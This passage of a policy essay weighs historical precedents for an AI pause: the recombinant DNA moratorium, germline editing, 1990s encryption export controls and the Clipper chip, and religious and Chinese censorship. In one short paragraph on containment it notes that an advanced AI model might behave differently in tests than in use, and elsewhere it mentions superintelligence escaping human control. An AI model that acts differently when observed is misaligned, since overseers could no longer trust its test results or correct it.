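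The pause on recombinant DNA research did not drift toward permanence the way Matthew Barnett expects an AI pause to. However, scientists held most of the seats on the committee that set the limits on the research.

### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the scientists worked at public institutions or universities. After 1976, anyone who broke the guidelines risked losing federal money, so enforcement did not require the state to watch private citizens. The original moratorium lacked even that penalty, but biologists do experiments largely to publish them, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation to other biologists.

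Scientists also had a selfish reason to comply. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Complying with the pause might prevent such restrictions. Scientists also gave up little by complying, because the letter left most of biology unaffected and promised a meeting within months at which they could argue for lifting the pause.

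Commercial pressure was weak. The Asilomar organizers noted in 1975 that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, and some proposals would have stopped the research pending a risk assessment, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The NIH guidelines therefore never bound private companies without federal funding, although most chose to follow them. By the time a 1980 Supreme Court ruling allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms, NIH had begun to relax the guidelines, so following them was less of a burden for companies. The case provides little evidence about whether restraint would hold when billions of dollars are at stake.

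Some biologists objected to caution from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would slow the search for a way to control cancer and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine. Later evidence supported Watson's view of the danger. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant bacteria without a demonstrated hazard, and some of those bacteria were producing insulin. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and a delay of a year or two did not stop the field from reaching these results.

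### Cambridge and the missing public

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something might "crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein", according to Cambridge Day (2026). The transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows that he told the professors to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations.

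The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. Meanwhile, seven residents who had known nothing about recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They agreed unanimously that the research should proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council made this law in February 1977.

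Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, and 130 companies now hold permits there. Local rules evidently did not drive the work away, though they were mild and the city had Harvard and MIT to attract companies. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the rules for companies, remembers that people took the scientists' restraint as an admission of guilt.

Historians and social scientists have criticized Asilomar for how much it left out. Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that the organizers excluded ethics and possible abuses and concentrated "on the means, not the ends". Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that scientists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best. Berg and Singer (1995), two of the organizers, viewed the conference more favorably in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, as the start of a new era of public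 discussion of science policy.

The Cambridge board supports the critics on one point, since it showed that ordinary people could master the subject and reach a sensible decision. But the residents changed the scientists' rules very little, which weakens the suspicion that scientists had written lax rules for themselves. The council had mainly asked whether the research endangered public health, so the wider questions still had no forum.

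Weapons were one of those questions. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make them, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. That treaty had come into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, but it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and still used genetic engineering in a secret weapons program, which the restraint of university biologists could not prevent.

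### One scientist breaks a norm

The human germline consists of the eggs, sperm and early embryos that pass genes to later generations. In the 2010s, the CRISPR-Cas9 technique made it much cheaper and easier to edit genes at a chosen place, including in embryos. David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were the first two names on a 2015 letter urging restraint in editing the germline, which Gizmodo Australia called "a direct echo" of the original. That December, an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions and raises the same problem of who decides when they are met.

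In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known of the plan, and some had tried to talk him out of it, but none made it public. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

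Governments have also backed the norm with law. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. The US Congress had already barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the procedure, and it has kept renewing the ban. Commercial interest in embryo editing has grown, however. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced $30 million in funding to study whether it could be done safely, while societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. By the end of that year nobody had announced another birth from edited embryos.

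The norm still seems to have had an effect even though He Jiankui broke it. It ensured that he met condemnation instead of the fame he had apparently expected, and it probably discouraged imitators. Low demand also helped, because parents can avoid most inherited diseases by screening embryos.

The value of such a norm depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. If harm grows with the number of people who do something, reducing many offenders to one is a great success. But one offender is enough to let a pathogen escape and possibly start a pandemic. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control think one offender would be enough there too, so the germline record does not reassure them.

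### Is AI another Asilomar?

The Future of Life Institute has encouraged the comparison. It held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017, and its 2023 letter listed germline editing among the technologies that society had paused. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) summarizes a study by Katja Grace that found similarities between recombinant DNA and AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. After some AI company leaders called for a slowdown, Fountain asked on NPR in October 2026 whether they could do what the geneticists had done (*Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, 2026). He described their situation as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

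Berg faced that problem too, when others took up the experiment he had dropped. His committee solved it by asking everyone to stop at the same time. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the Asilomar scientists were making a promise about their own conduct. Most people who sign letters about AI, by contrast, are asking someone else to stop.

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary to discuss the future of biotechnology, with AI among the themes. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that people ask whether each powerful new technology, including AI, is "another Asilomar moment". But a critique written for the anniversary, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, argues that scientific self-regulation wins public acquiescence for a while but eventually causes "reactive distrust".

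Quartz rejects part of the analogy on economic grounds. Berg had written that geneticists in the 1970s could easily meet and speak their minds because most worked in public institutions. Most AI scientists work for private companies, which no single funder can discipline as NIH disciplined universities. But AI is closer than embryo editing to the genetics of 1974 in that few organizations can train a frontier model, whereas embryo editing took only a small team.

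Containment works differently for AI, however, because stolen model weights will not die out as an escaped, weakened bacterium probably would. Biologists could also find out whether they had been too cautious by testing whether K-12 survived in the gut or passed on its genes. An advanced AI model might behave differently in a test than in use, so AI researchers would find it much harder to produce the kind of evidence that persuaded NIH to loosen its rules.

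## Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

The US government's attempt to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s is the strongest precedent for the view that governments cannot hold back information technology. The government used export law to slow the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can make sense of it, but gave up most of the attempt in 2000. Unlike the biologists' experiments of 1974, which required laboratories, encryption requires only a program, which anyone can copy.

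### Why the government treated encryption as a weapon

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. In public-key encryption, which researchers first published in the 1970s, each person has a pair of mathematically linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so people who have never met can communicate securely.

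American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), explained that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets keep vital information from the United States. The government therefore classed strong encryption as a munition, and Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the same laws covered rocket launchers. Americans could make, sell and use any encryption at home, but they needed a license to export it, or even to offer a free program for download.

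### PGP

In June 1991 a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, appeared on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Its author, the software engineer Phil Zimmermann, denied putting it on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether anyone had broken the export law, which carried a maximum sentence of 51 months in prison, as Arthur reported in The Independent.

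Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. One of them, William Keane, cautioned people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export", a remark that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list of privacy activists. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it could not have recalled the copies of PGP that people all over the world already had.

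### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced what it called "a voluntary program", according to a report by ACM (1994), an association of computer scientists. Companies could build strong encryption into their products and export them freely if they used the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to decrypt the data.

Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, traces the plan to a telephone scrambler that AT&T announced in 1992. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so they persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model, which soon disappeared from the market.

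A call between two Clipper phones worked as follows:

1. Each chip had a permanent key. Two agencies each held a share of it, and neither share was any use alone.
2. The phones agreed on a temporary key for the call.
3. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result along with the call, together with its serial number and a checksum, a short number for detecting tampering.
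4. Police with a wiretap read the serial number, obtained both shares from the agencies and rebuilt the permanent key. With that they could recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the accompanying data passed the checksum test, which was meant to stop people from leaving out the third step. In 1994 Blaze found that this test was weak because the checksum had only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try random data on a chip until some of it passed. The other phone would then accept the call, but the police would find nothing useful in the data. The flaw let people use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access, and it did not expose anyone's conversations.

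NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, answered that Clipper still met its basic objective of combining security with lawful wiretaps. Blaze thinks his discovery may have hastened Clipper's end but that the scheme would have failed anyway. A central store of keys was a tempting target for spies. Clipper also required a special chip when ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no cost. Only AT&T ever built a full product around Clipper. Criminals had no reason to choose the one kind of encryption that the police had said they could read. Because Clipper was voluntary, its failure is weak evidence about compulsory schemes.

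### Short keys

Companies could also export encryption without a back door if they made it weak. For much of the decade the usual limit was a 40-bit key. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, but the user barely notices the difference.

DES, the US government's own standard cipher, had 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours. At the same pace, other keys would take:

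| Key length | Possible keys | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 56 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 30 quintillion years |

If a small nonprofit could afford a machine that could break 56-bit encryption, so could any foreign intelligence service. The government could no longer defend 56-bit keys as safe for business, and faster computers would not help it break 128-bit keys.

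Foreign companies took advantage of this. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) collected their advertisements. JCP, a British firm, warned customers that an "amateur attack" had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours, presumably a reference to EFF's machine. The export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers had 40-bit keys, too weak for banking. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption, and by 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking.

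### How far encryption spread

Hoffman and colleagues, most of them at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, up from 656 products from 29 countries in a December 1997 survey. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. When the US government invited designs for a successor to DES, ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad. Some American companies bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. Belrose expects AI developers to respond to a pause in much the same way.

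The survey counted products, not the number of people who used them, and an industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of it. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets and that customers had no good way to judge the strength of a product's encryption. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it, but most people used whatever came with their software.

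In 2000 the U.S. government let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption without a special license. Years later, many products still needed a one-time technical review, and some sales to foreign governments still needed a license. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued in 2001 that encryption controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. That was a reasonable point about the mass market, but the group did not stay small. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, including the United States, and two-thirds of the suppliers were foreign.

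### Bernstein and the right to publish code

Export controls also affected scientists. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it, and the department said he needed one for the program, his academic paper and a set of instructions in plain English. Bernstein sued, with EFF representing him.

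In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The decision concerned source code, the form of a program that people write and read, which must be translated into machine-oriented object code before a computer can run it. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement that the state approve speech in advance, which American courts very rarely allow.

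The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The judges rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove constitutional protection. They also found it odd that the rules exempted code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk.

Much of the ruling, however, concerned procedure. Officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. A licensing scheme with firm deadlines and judicial review might have fared better. The judges also found that fear of the licensing officials was leading people to censor themselves. Software vendors had told the National Research Council that they held back criticism of the process because they were at the regulators' mercy. Nobody went to prison over Snuffle, but requiring a mathematician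 to get an arms license to publish a paper is at least somewhat repressive.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision that September to rehear the case with more judges, but the dispute ended before they could rule. The opinion has no legal force, although later courts often cite it. In 2000, in a challenge to the same rules, another appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects source code, but it left the government room to regulate what code does. In 2001, a third upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though it accepted that the program was partly speech.

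The most recent major ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is narrower still. A company challenged a state law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns. The judges held that code is not automatically protected, and that whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Relevant facts include the code's form, its purpose, and whether it passes from one person to another or from a person to a machine. The company had not described its files well enough to meet this test. It appealed, and *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond.

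### Are model weights speech?

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, law professor Rozenshtein (2024) argues that the First Amendment usually does not protect distributing weights. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing by looking at billions of numbers. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them, which makes weights more like object code. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. The Third Circuit's test seems to favor this view.

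Another Lawfare essay disagrees with Rozenshtein's, arguing that laws on large language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass. EFF also holds that "code is still speech" and that free expression depends on access to tools such as AI models. This argument is stronger for using models than for distributing their weights. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to run a model, but most people already use models without possessing the weights.

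Whether a pause on AI development would survive a challenge in American courts probably depends on which stage of development it covers. The judges in *Bernstein* contrasted the export rules with building permits, which an official could abuse to punish a newspaper but which give little opportunity for censorship. A cap on the size of training runs looks more like a building permit, while a ban on publishing AI research looks more like the treatment of Bernstein's paper. Proposals that cover research, including MIRI's draft treaty, would be much harder to defend in court.

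### An export control that worked within hours

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced an export control on access to an AI model.

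By the time prosecutors investigated PGP, the program was already on computers all over the world. Fable and Mythos ran on servers under Anthropic's control, and users received only the answers, so the government could withdraw the models without searching anyone's computer. But this also made the power easy to misuse. The Commerce Department sent the order as a confidential letter, and according to EFF, the order did not cover other models with similar hacking abilities. The legal basis was also doubtful, because Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

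The order did not restrict other developers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that, at about the same time, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released capable models that anyone could download. It conceded that an export control could still gain some time. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

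### How much the precedent proves

Encryption spread easily because the programs were small, cheap to run and easy to copy, and because businesses needed them to trade online. Businesses want AI at least as much, and a finished model, like PGP, is easy to copy and may be cheap to run. But training the next model requires a data center, which can't be copied like software. The history of encryption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a government could recall a model after its weights became public, but a poor reason to think that a government could not limit training.

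The controls also achieved more than their reputation suggests. PGP was available for free from 1991, yet for most of the decade the ordinary software that Americans sold abroad had weak encryption or none. Blaze writes that the threat of losing export licenses was enough to discourage the industry from building strong encryption into its products and standards. Large companies needed the world market and could not risk breaking the law. The government failed to stop determined individuals, but it slowed large companies for years, and an AI pause would mostly need to restrain large companies.

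That delay came while engineers were designing the foundations of the web, and Blaze thinks everyone has lived with the resulting poor security ever since. A pause on AI might likewise hold back protective uses along with dangerous ones. Security experts made this complaint about the Fable order, which took away a tool for finding and fixing software flaws.

The government could tolerate losing because it had other ways to get the information it wanted. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the readable text, or the key, usually exists on some computer that investigators can search or break into. The official US report for 2010 lists 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them and lost no evidence because of it. These figures predate the messaging apps that now encrypt everything by default, and they exclude any wiretaps that investigators never attempted because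 they expected encryption. Still, the disaster officials had predicted did not follow when the controls ended. Governments would have no such fallback against an AI system that nobody could correct after its release.

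## Censorship and surveillance: from the printing press to China's internet

When the US government tried to restrict encryption, courts could overrule it and companies could lobby against it. The Catholic Church in the sixteenth century and the Chinese Communist Party in the twenty-first faced far weaker opposition at home. Both responded to a new information technology with censorship on a scale that no American official could attempt, so their record is a harder test of the claim that such technology is hard to repress.

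### The Index of Forbidden Books

Printing with movable type spread across Europe after 1450, and at first it worked against the Church. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) summarizes research finding that cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to turn Protestant. Around 1517, when Martin Luther began his protest, authors whom the Church would later ban wrote about 60% of the books printed in the German cities that became Protestant.

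The Church and its allies responded with lists of forbidden books. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544, other cities and rulers followed, and Pope Paul IV published a Roman Index in 1559 that condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the faith. In Venice, inspectors searched the customs house, shops and warehouses, fined booksellers and burned what they found. Readers risked excommunication and the loss of their property. Pope Paul VI abolished the Index only in 1966, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

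To measure the effect, Becker and colleagues matched the lists to a catalog of about 710,000 editions printed between 1452 and 1650. For each list, they compared listed authors with unlisted authors in cities within 500 kilometers of the place that issued it, during the three decades before and after. A general change in what people read would affect both groups, so a drop among the listed authors alone would suggest that the list caused it. The table shows the chance that a listed author appeared in print in a given city in a given decade.

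| Index | Chance before the index | Fall afterward (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | 1.4 |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 1.7% | 0.4 (not statistically significant) |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The Paris index therefore cut the printing of forbidden authors by about two-thirds, and the Venetian index cut it by nearly three-quarters. The catalog covers only known books, so it may miss secret editions and somewhat overstate the decline. In Spain the index itself had little effect, probably because the Inquisition, founded in 1478, had already frightened printers away from such authors.

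Censorship was weaker across borders. The Paris index lowered the chance by 2.1 points inside France, but by only 1.3 in nearby cities abroad. Some of the Paris book trade moved to Lyon and other provincial towns, and printing in Holland increased. The later indexes had no measurable effect on Protestant authors, because Protestant cities kept printing them. The Rome and Parma indexes did reduce the printing of dissenting Catholics. Printers tended to obey more in areas where many towns were named after saints, which the economists treat as a rough sign of piety, so some printers may have agreed with the ban.

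*The unintended consequences of censorship* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2022) also finds that cities that defied the Index were better at attracting famous people. It uses a German dictionary of biography to compare where these people were born with where they died, which was usually where they had last worked. This evidence is weaker than the figures on printing, since a rich or tolerant city might have drawn both forbidden books and famous people for other reasons.

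### What Italy lost

Italy led Europe in scholarship around 1500 but had fallen far behind by 1700. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) asked how much of this decline the Index caused. They collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 and counted each scholar's publications in today's library catalogs, including new editions published after the scholar's death. The table shows the median number of publications for scholars with at least one.

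| | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–1679 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| France | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |

The Church censored few scholars, but they were the most successful ones. It banned work by 11% of those active between 1470 and 1539, often after their deaths, and the median censored scholar had nearly 13 times as many publications as the median for all scholars. By 1680–1749 the share had fallen to 5% and the ratio to about six. The Church may have become more lenient, or talented people may have learned to choose safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable mathematician in Rome, gave up mathematics for Church law.

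To separate censorship from other causes, the two economists built a model in which every book either conforms to Church doctrine or does not. Each generation of authors reads a sample of the books left by the previous one and builds on the best of each kind. Printers then choose which manuscripts to publish. The number and quality of nonconformist books rise or fall together, because when more of them are available, an author is more likely to find a very good one, writes a better nonconformist manuscript as a result, and has a better chance of getting it printed.

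This makes the model very sensitive. Its equations imply that the odds of a book being nonconformist are squared from one 70-year period to the next. If censors remove a share *c* of the nonconformist books each time, the rule is approximately

next period's odds = (1 − *c*) × (this period's odds)²

Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that 52% of authors were nonconformist in 1470–1539 and that *c* was 18%. Under the rule, the share rises from 52% to 54%, 58% and then 65% without censorship, but falls to 49%, 43% and then 32% with it. The last figure is close to the 29% that the full model gives for 1680–1749. The censors only had to push nonconformist books below half of the total, after which the decline reinforced itself.

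The economists conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per Italian scholar would have been 43% higher, which is not the same as 43% more publications. Half of the effect came from books that later authors could not read, and half from talented people moving into approved subjects. Italy's economic troubles had about a quarter as much effect as censorship. The 43% figure depends heavily on the squaring that the model assumes, and it can't be checked by experiment. But Italy's decline relative to northern Europe is visible in the raw counts, and Spain, where the Inquisition was strongest, did even worse.

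The Church did not stop the ideas from spreading. In 1616 it condemned the Copernican view that the earth moves around the sun, and it took Copernicus off the Index in 1846, long after astronomers everywhere had accepted his view. Italian Jesuits fought the mathematics of the infinitely small, but mathematicians in other countries developed it into calculus. A restriction that covered only part of Europe made that part lose its lead, and Belrose fears a partial pause on AI would do the same.

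The Italian record is also somewhat encouraging for supporters of a pause. Censors who missed four out of five nonconformist books could still change what a whole profession worked on, because ambitious people prefer careers without trouble. A partial restriction on frontier AI might similarly lead researchers to move to other work, though it might also discourage them from studying neighboring subjects that nobody meant to restrict.

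### Censorship by friction

China has controlled its internet much better than Bill Clinton expected in 2000, when he compared the task to nailing Jell-O to the wall. In the mid-2010s its "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites, kept users in mainland China from reaching 12 of the world's 100 busiest sites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, as well as nine of the 20 leading news sites. Yet anyone could get past it with a virtual private network, or VPN, a program that sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad. Some VPNs were free, and others cost up to $25 a month. The government could have disrupted them far more thoroughly than it did, but many businesses relied on them.

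The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explained why such a leaky wall works. She distinguishes three methods of censorship:

- Fear means threatening people with punishment. In practice the government mostly threatens prominent people, such as journalists, activists and users with many followers.
- Friction means making information costly to reach without making it unreachable. The Great Firewall is one example, and the removal of social media posts is another.
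- Flooding means drowning out unwelcome news. Government workers write an estimated 448 million social media posts a year under false names, mostly cheering for the state and timed to distract from a crisis.

Friction makes information slower and more expensive to get, which deters most people. Surveys found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents used a VPN. Mainland China had around 100 times as many people online as Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, but about the same number of regular Twitter users. When researchers asked people who knew about VPNs why they didn't use one, many said they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

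The method also attracts little attention. Only half of the urban internet users in one survey knew that the Great Firewall existed, and a person who can't open a page may blame the connection. People who notice censorship tend to become angry. *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), a later review by Roberts, lists three requirements for resisting censorship: awareness of it, a motive to look for information, and the resources to get around the barrier. Friction doesn't create any of these in people who lack them, and VPN users were richer, younger and better educated than other people.

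Friction falls between the two outcomes that opponents of a pause predict, futility and tyranny. It changes the behavior of hundreds of millions of people mainly by pressuring internet providers, platforms and publishers, and most people who evade it go unpunished. It is still repression, and the same system imprisons journalists. Friction works only when a government can tolerate some evasion. The Chinese Communist Party has largely succeeded if it keeps 95% of people away from foreign news, but a ban on building a dangerous AI system may fail if one group evades it.

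### Free access that few students used

Cost is not the only obstacle to evading Chinese censorship, since free VPNs have not undone it. Chen and Yang (2018) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* with students at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 without mentioning censorship and set aside 331 who already had tools to bypass it. They gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the rest a fast VPN, free for 18 months. The students knew that the service recorded which foreign websites they visited.

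Only 55% of the students who received just the VPN activated it, while 86% of those who received a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated that within a week. Active VPN users went to Google, YouTube and social media, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news. They do not seem to have been afraid, since 77% of the men and 62% of the women viewed pornography over the recorded connection at least once.

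Some of the students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, newsletters told them about blocked websites and how their coverage of sensitive events differed. This had almost no effect. For the next two months, the researchers paid them $2.50 for each correct quiz answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students who had activated the VPN then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, compared with about 13 minutes for American subscribers.

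The payments ended in March 2016, but a year later the encouraged students were still reading more foreign news. They were also visiting Wikipedia more often and reading for longer in weeks with more censored stories. At the end of the experiment, 23% of them paid to keep the service.

Reading changed the students' views. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, newly exposed students reported 21% less trust in the Chinese government than unexposed students and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They also expected slower economic growth, but were no more likely to protest. The most critical students responded by thinking about leaving, as some German thinkers had done four centuries earlier.

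Knowledge of censored events spread little beyond the students who had read about them. A student whose roommate had read about an event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simulation based on these results, Chen and Yang found that giving many more students free VPNs would leave most of the student body uninformed, but that also encouraging every student to read uncensored news would inform nearly all of them. The censorship therefore depended on people not knowing what they were missing, which made it easy to maintain but also fragile.

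The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and 22% of them had already bought a VPN, so other people may have responded differently. A government would also be unlikely to let anyone pay millions of students to read the New York Times. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption, common since the 1990s, that people will seek out forbidden information as soon as they have the technology to reach it.

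### When Instagram disappeared

A year earlier, the government had accidentally created strong demand for VPNs. Protests began in Hong Kong on September 26, 2014, and three days later China blocked Instagram, which millions of mainland users visited mostly for entertainment. Roberts and William Hobbs studied how those users responded.

Almost half of the Instagram users stopped posting, while the other 53% got around the block. In a single day, VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth, and Roberts and Hobbs believe that people downloaded millions of VPNs. Users with the most likes and comments, and so the most to lose, were the most likely to stay on Instagram.

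People who get a VPN to reach one blocked site can also use it to reach others, which Hobbs and Roberts call a "gateway effect". On the day China blocked Instagram, the rate at which people in mainland China created Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. There was no such rise in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, so the protests there do not explain the increase on their own. Nearly 80% of the accounts that the new users first followed belonged to figures from entertainment, the arts or sports, but within a day or so the new users were discussing Hong Kong politics about as often as longer-standing users. People also turned to blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square and about China's leaders.

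The Beijing students were given a VPN but had no habit that required one. Instagram's users had to find their own, but their existing habit mattered more. Friction works when it keeps people from starting something and acceptable substitutes are available. It works badly when a government suddenly takes away something people use every day. In Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts calls crises and sudden, visible censorship the method's "Achilles heel".

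A restriction on AI would face the same problem if it removed models that people already use. More than a billion people use AI, and many would look for a copy or a foreign service, which might be less safe than the one they lost. A pause on training new models would take nothing away from users. It would provoke companies and investors, who are fewer and easier to find but much better at lobbying.

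### AI as an instrument of the state

Unlike books and websites, which give citizens information, facial recognition software, which identifies people from camera images, mainly gives whoever runs the cameras information about citizens. Police can use it to identify who attended a demonstration, which once took informers and a long time.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of Chinese government contracts with data on AI companies and on social unrest across China since the early 2010s. Unrest in a locality led public security agencies there to buy more facial recognition, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This can work without changing anyone's opinions, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home.

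The purchases also helped the companies that won the contracts, which went on to develop more new products for both government and commercial customers, according to SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*. A police contract brings in money and may also give a company large collections of face images to train better software. The economists describe a loop in which unrest leads to purchases that strengthen both the government and the companies, and the companies then have better tools to sell.

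In early modern Italy, repression and innovation worked against each other because the Church feared the new knowledge. But a government that wants a technology as a tool of control has good reason to fund it, so repression can speed up some work while slowing the work it forbids. The Great Firewall slows some work. Chinese scientists have complained that it stifles research, and 71% of American companies in China told their chamber of commerce that blocked websites hurt their business.

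Chatbots give censors another opportunity. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot gained a worldwide audience in January 2025, and users quickly found that it would not discuss the Tiananmen killings. An outright refusal is visible censorship, which makes people angry. An answer that left out the killings would be much harder to recognize as censorship, because a chatbot usually gives one answer where a search engine gives a page of links. Language models could also make flooding almost free, since they can write in moments what now takes large numbers of government workers.

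Democratic governments want these capabilities too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose, and it declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

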